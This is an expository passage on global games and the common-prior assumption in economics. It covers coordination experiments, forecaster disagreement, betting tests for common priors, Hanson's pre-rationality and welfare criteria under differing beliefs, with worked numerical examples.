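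Later work suggests that people rely on a simple rule: they treat every share of participants as equally likely and choose the best response to that belief. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) studies games in which the players are not all in the same position. In such games, the theory requires players to hold different beliefs at their cutoffs, as in Sákovics and Steiner's model of groups with different costs. But Heinemann finds that the best response to a uniform belief predicts individual choices better than the global-game solution does. His subjects seem not to have allowed for how their own position differed from the others'.

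### Attacking again after a failure

In her 2008 thesis, *Essays in macroeconomics and experiments*, Shurchkov tests the dynamic game of Angeletos and colleagues, in which agents may attack again if the status quo survives. As the theory predicts, subjects attack less when the status quo is stronger or attacking costs more, and a failed attack discourages another unless new information arrives. But they attack more often than the theory predicts. Shurchkov traces this to their beliefs about how many others will attack, which are also too high.

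Another experiment in the thesis tests directly for multiple equilibria. An outsider makes an announcement that contains no information about the state. Subjects should ignore it if there is only one equilibrium, but it could help them choose among several. The announcement had a significant effect only when the flow of information allowed several equilibria, and it seems to have worked by changing what subjects expected others to do. Shurchkov's result suggests that multiplicity matters in practice when people have a signal to coordinate on, even though cutoffs were stable in the public sessions of Heinemann and colleagues.

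### Do people still disagree when they can see each other's forecasts?

Professional forecasters are a good place to look for differing priors, because they follow the same statistics and can read each other's published forecasts. In *Why do forecasters disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) studied forecasts of American economic growth and inflation. The forecasters disagreed most about the distant future, where private information is of little use, and their differences persisted over time. The paper attributes this pattern to different priors or different models of the economy, and concludes that differences in information can't explain it.

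Ordinary investors show a similar pattern. Giglio, Maggiori, Stroebel and Utkus (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, repeatedly surveyed clients of the fund company Vanguard about their expectations for the stock market and the economy. Respondents differed widely, and those who were optimistic or pessimistic tended to stay that way. Characteristics such as age and wealth explained only a small part of these differences.

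These studies make it implausible that σ_μ is exactly zero, but they don't show that it is large enough to ensure a unique equilibrium. A forecaster may differ from the consensus year after year because she has a different model, a lasting source of private information, or a professional interest in standing out. Forecasting growth is also different from forecasting whether a bank or a currency peg can survive an attack.

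### How to measure the spread of priors

The condition σ_μ ≥ 0.399 uses a scale on which the size of the attack matters only when θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a central bank would abandon its peg without any attack if its reserves were below $20 billion, and could keep the peg even if every speculator attacked if they were above $60 billion. One unit of θ is then $40 billion, so the condition requires speculators' prior estimates of the reserves to have a standard deviation of at least about $16 billion.

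Economists can't measure people's priors by asking for estimates before any news arrives, because in practice people always have some information. Surveys of current forecasts don't isolate the prior either, because each forecast mixes it with private information in unknown proportions.

One way to separate the two is to follow the same forecasters through many similar episodes. Suppose each forecaster's prior differs from the average prior by the same amount every time, while her signal errors are new each time. The gap between her forecast and the average then has a lasting part, which reflects her prior, and a passing part, which reflects her latest signal error. Suppose the standard deviation across forecasters is 0.2 for the lasting part and 0.25 for the passing part.

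The economist can convert the 0.2 into σ_μ by dividing it by the weight on the prior, α_p/(α_x + α_p). She can find this weight by observing how forecasters respond to a public report of known quality. If a report with a precision of 8 moves every forecaster halfway towards it, then α_x + α_p is also 8. The passing part's standard deviation, √α_x/(α_x + α_p), is 0.25, so √α_x = 0.25 × 8 = 2 and both precisions are 4. The prior therefore has a weight of one half, and σ_μ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

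In this example, the forecasts in a single survey would have a standard deviation of 0.32. An economist who mistook this for σ_μ would conclude that disagreement alone couldn't guarantee a unique equilibrium, although it is just large enough to do so.

With this method, experimenters would mistake a lasting difference in how people read their signals for a difference in priors. They could avoid the problem by letting subjects pool their signals, as Ana and Ben did on the train. Suppose α_x is 1, α_p is 4 and σ_μ is 0.4, and subjects share all their signals in groups of five. Subjects with the same prior would then agree exactly. Those with different priors would still give their priors a weight of 4/9, so their estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The experimenters would have to ask about a real unknown quantity, such as next month's inflation rate, instead of telling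 subjects how the computer draws the state.

### How to measure sentiment

None of the experiments above measures q, the probability a player gives to the other having the higher signal. Szkup and Trevino ask subjects how likely their partner is to act. A subject who gives a high answer may think that her partner has probably seen a higher signal, or that he acts at lower signals than she does. Szkup and Trevino note that their formula fits either explanation. Asking subjects for q as well would help distinguish the two. If a subject gives her partner a 94% chance of acting but only a 50% chance of having the higher signal, she is optimistic about his cutoff, not about the signal errors.

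For larger groups, the corresponding question is what share of the others are more optimistic than the respondent. Under a common prior, the answers must average 50% over many people and many occasions, because on average half of the others are more optimistic. The average on a single occasion can differ. For example, if a project is much weaker than the shared prior suggested, most respondents get signals below the prior mean and expect the others' estimates to be closer to that mean than their own, so the average answer is above 50%. An average that stayed near 60% over many occasions would be evidence against a common prior.

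## Is a common prior a reasonable default?

Most economic models in which people have different information assume that they all started from one prior, even though forecasters and investors disagree for years. Part of the reason is technical. When players don't know each other's information, a model has to specify what each believes about the others' information, about the others' beliefs, and so on. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi replaced these hierarchies of beliefs with a set of types for each player and a single probability distribution over all combinations of types. Chance draws a combination, then each player learns her own type and uses Bayes' rule to form beliefs about everything else. The result is an ordinary game with a chance move at the start, so Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists applies to it.

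*Data as Commodity* (2025), a study of how to price data, describes a limitation of assuming a common prior. Under this assumption, people's beliefs can differ only because their information differs, never because they have different models of the world. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine. Harsanyi also considered players with different priors, which he called the "inconsistent case", but Aumann observes in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) that few economists took up the idea.

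Global games don't need a common prior to guarantee that an equilibrium exists. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) notes that most existence proofs assume a common prior, but that games with strategic complements are an exception, and the attack game is one of these. The case for a common prior in global games therefore has to rest on what rational people should believe, or on the discipline it imposes on economists.

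### Why should probabilities be less personal than tastes?

In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which most economists follow, each person has her own utilities and her own probabilities. Aumann argues that economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities because utilities express tastes, which cannot be biased, whereas people often criticise each other for wishful thinking. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what one ought to enjoy. He concludes that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

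Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, starts by asking whether a common prior is a reasonable default. The appeal to experts shows that some probability estimates are better than others, but not that only one is reasonable. The appeal works well for rain, where forecasters have long records to learn from. Nobody has a long record of the same government defending the same currency in the same circumstances, and experts on currency crises disagree.

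Morris thinks the strongest objection to a common prior comes from a theorem that Aumann himself proved. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) shows that if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana gives an event probability 0.7. Then she gives it 0.7 in every situation that their common knowledge doesn't rule out, so the prior probability of the event, given that one of these situations holds, is also 0.7. The same reasoning applies to Ben's probability, and since he has the same prior, his probability must be 0.7 too.

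Apparently rational people often disagree in public. Morris concludes that an assumption that rules this out will fail to explain important features of the world.

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that the theorem requires more than a common prior. Among other things, it must be common knowledge what that prior is and that everyone updates on it by Bayes' rule. When Ana and Ben on the train shared a prior, they could agree on 10 minutes only because each could work out what tip the other had heard. If each instead thought that the other had heard nothing and had always expected the time they stated, 7 minutes for Ana and 13 for Ben, neither would learn anything from the other, and they would go on disagreeing despite their shared prior. Public disagreement is therefore evidence against a commonly known common prior, which the standard global game assumes,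 but not against a shared prior that people fail to recognise.

### Can anything happen without a common prior?

Aumann's more practical argument is that models with free priors predict too little. He illustrates it with a game in which Ana chooses a row, Ben chooses a column, and Ben pays Ana the amount shown.

| | Ben: left | Ben: middle | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
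| Ana: middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Ana: bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Ana can guarantee herself at least 1 euro by choosing top, and Ben can limit his loss to 1 euro by choosing left. Under a common prior, rational players choose top and left. Now suppose each player instead uses a private cue to pick one of the other two options. Ana thinks she will then win 9 two-thirds of the time and lose 9 otherwise, while Ben thinks she will lose 9 two-thirds of the time and win 9 otherwise. Each expects to win 3, more than the 2 that Ana would get from top or Ben from left. Both are choosing rationally, even though the game is zero-sum.

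Aumann adds that in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions, suitably different priors let both players expect almost their highest possible payoffs. He thinks that a theory allowing such priors hides the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to study.

This example requires that players have no dominated actions, so the deletion of dominated strategies cannot begin. In Izmalkov and Yildiz's investment game, deletion leaves one action at almost every signal. Players can still disagree about the errors in their signals, but differing beliefs about each other's strategies no longer affect their actions. How much freedom differing priors give an economist therefore depends on the game.

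### What does a prior mean if nobody ever held it?

In a laboratory experiment, there is a moment before the computer draws θ when all subjects know only its distribution. There was no such moment before the attack on the Mexican peso. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman 2007) summarizes the objection that people have different experiences from birth, so there was never a time when everyone had the same information.

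Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, turned this into an objection about what the assumption means. If the states in a model only describe what people now believe about the world and each other, the stage before anyone had information is a fiction, and it isn't clear what assuming a common prior means. If we take that stage literally, Gul argues, the model is no longer Bayesian, and he finds it problematic that players have beliefs about their own actions.

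Aumann replied the same year that the assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in Lederman). This reply restates the principle without explaining what it would look like among people who have no prior stage. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, judges Aumann's defence purely formal for this kind of reason.

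A better answer to Gul describes the assumption in terms of present beliefs alone. Bonanno and Nehring (1998) do this for one of Gul's examples in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*. Ana knows whether it is raining. Ben doesn't, and he gives rain a probability of either 40% or 50%. Ana doesn't know which of the two it is, and thinks them equally likely whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge. Suppose a ticket pays the following number of cents.

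| | Ben gives rain 40% | Ben gives rain 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Raining | 0 | 22 |
| Dry | 20 | 2 |

If it is raining, Ana expects the ticket to pay 11 cents, the average of 0 and 22. If it is dry, she also expects 11, the average of 20 and 2. Ben expects 12 cents whether his probability is 40% or 50%. Ana would therefore be willing to sell him the ticket for 11.5 cents, and he would be willing to buy it. Each expects to gain half a cent in every possible situation, and both know this.

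No common prior fits these beliefs. Ana's beliefs require Ben's two opinions to be equally likely whether or not it rains, so his opinion would carry no information about the weather. Rain would then have to be equally probable under both opinions, but Ben gives it a probability of 40% under one and 50% under the other.

In any model with finitely many states, present beliefs fit a common prior if and only if there is no bet from which everyone expects to gain in every state. Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, credits the proof for finite models to Morris and an extension to some infinite models to Yossi Feinberg. If there is a common prior, Ana's expected gains, averaged under that prior, equal her average gain from the bet, and the same holds for Ben. Since one person's gain is the other's loss, the two averages add up to zero and can't both be positive. Conversely,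 the priors that could have produced Ana's present beliefs form a convex set, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and so do the priors that could have produced Ben's. If the two sets have no prior in common, a plane separates them, and the coefficients of that plane are the payments in a bet that both would accept.

*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet 1996) gives a test that doesn't use bets. One asks Ana what she expects the ticket to pay, then asks Ben what he expects her answer to be, then asks Ana what she expects Ben's answer to be, and so on. Present beliefs fit a common prior if and only if, for every quantity, these chains of questions lead to the same number whoever answers first. With the rain ticket, the chain that starts with Ana stays at 11 and the one that starts with Ben stays at 12, so their beliefs don't fit a common prior.

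So the common-prior assumption has a meaning even without a prior stage. It rules out bets that everyone, in every situation, would want to accept. Bonanno and Nehring propose treating this kind of agreement as the basic property and the prior as a mathematical way of representing it. But people who bet on elections or trade speculatively against each other may well violate the assumption.

### Bets in a global game

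The betting test distinguishes the two kinds of disagreement that matter for the threshold. In Izmalkov and Yildiz's game with q = 0.8, suppose Ana and Ben each bet a euro that the other's signal is higher. Each expects to gain 60 cents, however small the noise is.

In Kuhle's game, where people disagree about θ, the bet is harder to find. Suppose Ana's prior mean is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.7, with α_x = 1 and α_p = 4. A security could pay θ minus one-sixth of the sum of their two signals. Subtracting the signals cancels the effect of each person's private information on what the security is worth to them. If Ana's signal is 0.9, for example, she estimates both θ and Ben's signal at 0.42, so the security is worth 0.42 − (0.9 + 0.42)/6 = 0.2 to her. She values it at 0.2 whatever her signal is, and Ben always values it at about 0.47. Both would gladly trade at a price in between.

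The gap between these values is about 65% of the security's standard deviation. If we raise the signal precision to 100 and adjust the security so that the signals still cancel out, the gap falls to about 11% of the standard deviation. As signals improve, disagreement about θ gives people less to bet on and has less effect on the threshold, while disagreement about rank gives them as much to bet on as before.

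### How far from a common prior?

Hellman uses bets to test the claim that without a common prior "anything is possible". He measures how far a set of beliefs is from having a common prior. With two players, he considers the priors that would produce each player's present beliefs and picks one for each player so that the two are as close as possible. The prior distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two priors give to the same event. It is zero when there is a common prior.

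In the rain example, Ana's closest prior gives 5/22 to each of the two rainy situations and 6/22 to each of the two dry ones. Ben's gives 4/22 to the situation where it is raining and he thinks the chance of rain is 40%, and 6/22 to each of the others. The prior distance is therefore 1/22.

Hellman proves that if the best and worst outcomes of a bet are two euros apart, the players can't all expect to gain more than δ euros in every state. The rain ticket's outcomes are 22 cents apart, so the limit for Ana and Ben is half a cent each. The sale at 11.5 cents gives each of them exactly that expected gain, so no other bet of this size could give both of them more.

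The theorem also limits how far sentiment can move behaviour. In a version of the investment game with finitely many signals, the one-euro bet on whose signal is higher gives each player an expected gain of 2q − 1. This can't exceed δ, so q can't exceed 1/2 by more than δ/2. The reverse bet gives the same limit when q is below 1/2. Since the cutoff is 1 − q, it must lie within δ/2 of the common-prior value of 0.5. With a prior distance δ of 0.1, the cutoff is between 0.45 and 0.55. A cutoff of 0.2 requires a prior distance of at least 0.6, which is a great deal of disagreement. An economist who can bound δ can therefore make predictions almost as sharp as those of the common-prior theory.

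However, the measure depends only on present beliefs. In another of Hellman's examples, a number from 1 to 8 is unknown. One player's prior gives 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each and 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. The other's gives 1 to 4 a probability of 1/16 each and 5 to 8 a probability of 3/16 each. The first player then learns whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and the other learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. Each now thinks the remaining numbers are equally likely, as if both had started with a uniform prior over all eight. So although their priors differed, there is no bet from which both would expect to gain whatever the number is.

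Something similar happened in the chain of 600 states, where both players always invested because of doubts they thought very improbable. At every state, their beliefs fit a common prior in which each state is half as likely as the one before, so δ is zero. Their actual priors differed greatly, but only an observer who knew how often each player expected the odd case would notice. This agrees with Lipman's finding that a common prior mainly restricts how often beliefs occur.

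Whether a common prior is a strong assumption also depends on which states each player can tell apart. Hellman and Dov Samet show that, for two players, the number of information sets matters, provided that no group of states is cut off from the rest. If the players together have one more information set than there are states, as in the chain with its 600 states and 601 information sets, any beliefs are consistent with a common prior. If they have fewer, as in the rain example with its four states and four information sets, such consistency is rare, in the sense that small changes to the beliefs destroy it. In a global game, each signal is compatible with many values of θ and many signals for the others, so there are far fewer information sets than states, and a common prior is a demanding assumption.

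### Where would different priors come from?

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that a rational person who knows that her prior differs from others' must also hold odd beliefs about how people acquire priors. In the usual model everyone knows everyone's prior, so nobody can wonder how things might have turned out otherwise. Hanson adds an earlier point of view from which each person has a pre-prior, a probability distribution over both the world and the priors that people end up with. He then requires the two to fit together. If r_i is the pre-prior of person i and p_i her prior, then for any event E,

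r_i(E | p_1, p_2, …, p_N) = p_i(E).

In words, her prior is what she would believe if she started from her pre-prior and learned only which prior nature had assigned to each person. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. He doesn't assume that people share a pre-prior.

His example is two astronomers who have seen the same data and disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first puts the probability that it is infinite at 80% and the second at 30%. By the equation, the first must think the universe is infinite with probability 80% if nature assigned the priors as it did, and with probability 30% if it assigned them the other way round. So he must believe that a swap of priors would be evidence about the size of the universe. He must also believe that the other astronomer's prior carries no further information about that size once he knows his own.

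Genes and upbringing have nothing to do with the size of the universe. If a gene makes people optimistic, for example, chance determines whether a person or her sister inherits it. An astronomer who accepts this must give an infinite universe the same probability regardless of who holds which prior, and the equation then implies that the two priors are equal. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

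The argument applies to Kuhle's speculators, who know that others have different priors but do not revise their own. If they attribute their optimism about a currency to temperament, pre-rationality requires them to give it up. To keep it, they would need to believe that whatever made them optimistic was connected with the currency's actual prospects, and that whatever made the others pessimistic was not.

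Pre-rationality is a demanding condition, though. In a forum exchange, *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, a reader suspects that he would have held far less rational beliefs if he had been born in the Dark Ages. He sees this as a mistake his alternative self would have made, with no bearing on what he should believe now. Hanson replies that such a person is indeed not pre-rational, and that his own aim was to rule out the claim that sane people can reasonably have different priors. Hanson's argument is more useful as a standard for people who want to be rational than as a description of traders, who may never have asked where their opinions came from.

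### Disagreement that outlasts the data

Savage argued that after enough observations all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions, which would make a common prior a good approximation wherever people have long experience. But in the model of Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, people with different priors still disagree after many observations because they aren't sure how to interpret the data.

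Suppose a bank is either sound or unsound, and each month a public indicator is either good or bad. After many years, Ana and Ben agree that the indicator is good in 60% of months. Ana thinks this frequency is three times as likely for a sound bank as for an unsound one, while Ben thinks it equally likely for both. If both initially thought the bank had a 50% chance of being sound, Ana now puts the chance at 75% and Ben still puts it at 50%. More months of data won't bring them to agreement, because both already know the frequency and disagree only about what it implies about the bank. Starting with the same opinion of the bank therefore doesn't guarantee that they will agree after seeing the same data.

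Conversation can also fail to bring beliefs together. In *Public Disagreement* (2012), Rajiv Sethi and Muhamet Yildiz study people who have different priors, can't observe each other's, and keep announcing their beliefs until nobody has anything new to say. When Ben tells Ana that he expects the train to be 13 minutes late, she can't tell whether he has heard bad news or is a pessimist. If people's priors are independent, some information stays private. In a large group, the remaining disagreement is about as large as the disagreement in their priors.

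Liang (2019), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, proposes a middle course between a common prior and unrestricted priors. Players see the same data but may learn from it in different ways, and it is common ground among them that everyone uses some rule from a given class. If the class contains only one rule, the players have a common prior. A larger class allows more disagreement, so an economist has to specify which learning rules she considers possible. In a model of a currency crisis, these might be the forecasting methods that banks use.

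### Does equilibrium make sense when priors differ?

A further difficulty is that equilibrium in a global game with differing priors requires agents to be right about each other's strategies while disagreeing about the distribution of θ. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, ask how this could come about. The natural explanation is that agents have played the game many times, but the experience that teaches them how others behave usually also teaches them how often each θ occurs, so their priors converge. They conclude that learning would lead to an equilibrium without a common prior only under quite restrictive assumptions.

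Izmalkov and Yildiz accept the objection but reply that their own results rest on deletion, not on equilibrium. The reply covers Kuhle's game when D is at least 0.399, because deletion then leads to a single threshold. It also covers the game with a public report on θ, as long as the spread of tipping points is large enough. It doesn't cover cases with several equilibria, such as the running example with σ_μ = 0.2, which has thresholds of 0.11, 0.5 and 0.89. There, deletion shows only that the status quo falls if θ is below 0.11 and survives if θ is above 0.89. Predicting the outcome for θ in between requires assuming that agents who disagree about θ agree on which threshold to expect.

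If agents disagree about the threshold, all three predictions can fail. Suppose half of them, whatever their prior means, expect a threshold of 0.89 and the other half expect 0.11. When θ is 0.5, about 93% of the first half and 7% of the second attack, so half of the population attacks. The status quo therefore falls whenever θ is below 0.5, and both groups are wrong about the threshold. Since agents in this model can disagree about θ, it would be natural for them to disagree about the threshold too.

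Kuhle's condition for uniqueness therefore matters more than it would under a common prior. Below 0.399, the common-prior theory has several equilibria, and experience might lead people to one of them. When priors differ, experience that could teach people which threshold to expect would also reduce σ_μ, making several equilibria more likely. Kuhle's model is most convincing for rare events on which people have strong and different opinions, and for those events it needs D to be large.

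In games with a market price or a public measure of the attack, the difficulty arises even when the equilibrium is unique. A trader learning about θ from a price must know how strongly the others respond to their signals, and an agent learning from the size of an attack must know the others' cutoffs. Both inferences assume knowledge of the equilibrium strategies, so iterated deletion of dominated strategies doesn't directly justify them.

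### Differing priors as a tool

Economists who drop the common prior often do so because it rules out what they want to study. Izmalkov and Yildiz list examples from work on financial markets, bargaining, information sharing and the theory of the firm. *Data as Commodity* studies companies that buy data to compete with each other. Under a common prior, the companies with the least data would expect the better-informed ones to exploit them and would take that into account when deciding whether to take part. With differing priors, each company believes the game is fair and symmetric, and the market keeps operating.

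*Quantifying Confidence* (George-Marios Angeletos, Fabrice Collard and Harris Dellas, 2018) applies the approach to business cycles. In its model economy, many islands trade with each other. People on each island think that their own information is unbiased but that the information on other islands is biased, and this perceived bias changes over time. When it rises, everyone expects others to be optimistic and spend more, so they produce and hire more, although nobody's view of technology has changed. This mechanism accounts for a large part of the movements in output and hours worked in the paper's estimated models.

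This is the same device as the perceived bias that moved the threshold of an attack, and its appeal is mainly practical. With a common prior, changes in people's beliefs about others' beliefs require private signals that never become exact, and the economist has to track an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. A perceived bias reduces all of this to one number. Because that number represents uncertainty about what others will do, a good fit to the data doesn't show that people literally have different priors.

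### Whose beliefs should count?

When people share a prior, an economist can ask whether a policy makes them better off on average, but when their priors differ, the average depends on whose probabilities she uses. In Aumann's game, suppose that Ana and Ben must each pay 1 to play. Each expects to win 3, so each expects to gain 2 overall. But their winnings always cancel out, so together they are certain to lose 2. By the usual test, any change that everyone prefers counts as an improvement, so playing the game counts as one despite the certain loss.

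Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, suggest a way to judge such cases without deciding who is right. A planner rejects an arrangement if it is inefficient under each person's beliefs and under every weighted average of them. Aumann's game with an entry fee fails this test because the total payoff is −2 under any beliefs. A trade between two speculators also fails if they trade only because they disagree about a currency peg and they pay a broker to do it.

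The test is inconclusive when the answer depends on whose beliefs are used. In the attack game with α_x = α_p = 4, c = 1/2, and prior means that average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is 0.65. Before any signals arrive, an agent with a prior mean of 0 thinks the status quo has a 90% chance of falling, one with the average prior mean thinks the chance is 69%, and one with a prior mean of 0.8 thinks it is 38%. Suppose the fall would cost society 1, and a government could prevent it for certain by spending 0.6 in advance. The first two agents would want the government to pay and the third would not, so a planner who considers all their beliefs can't choose between paying and not paying.
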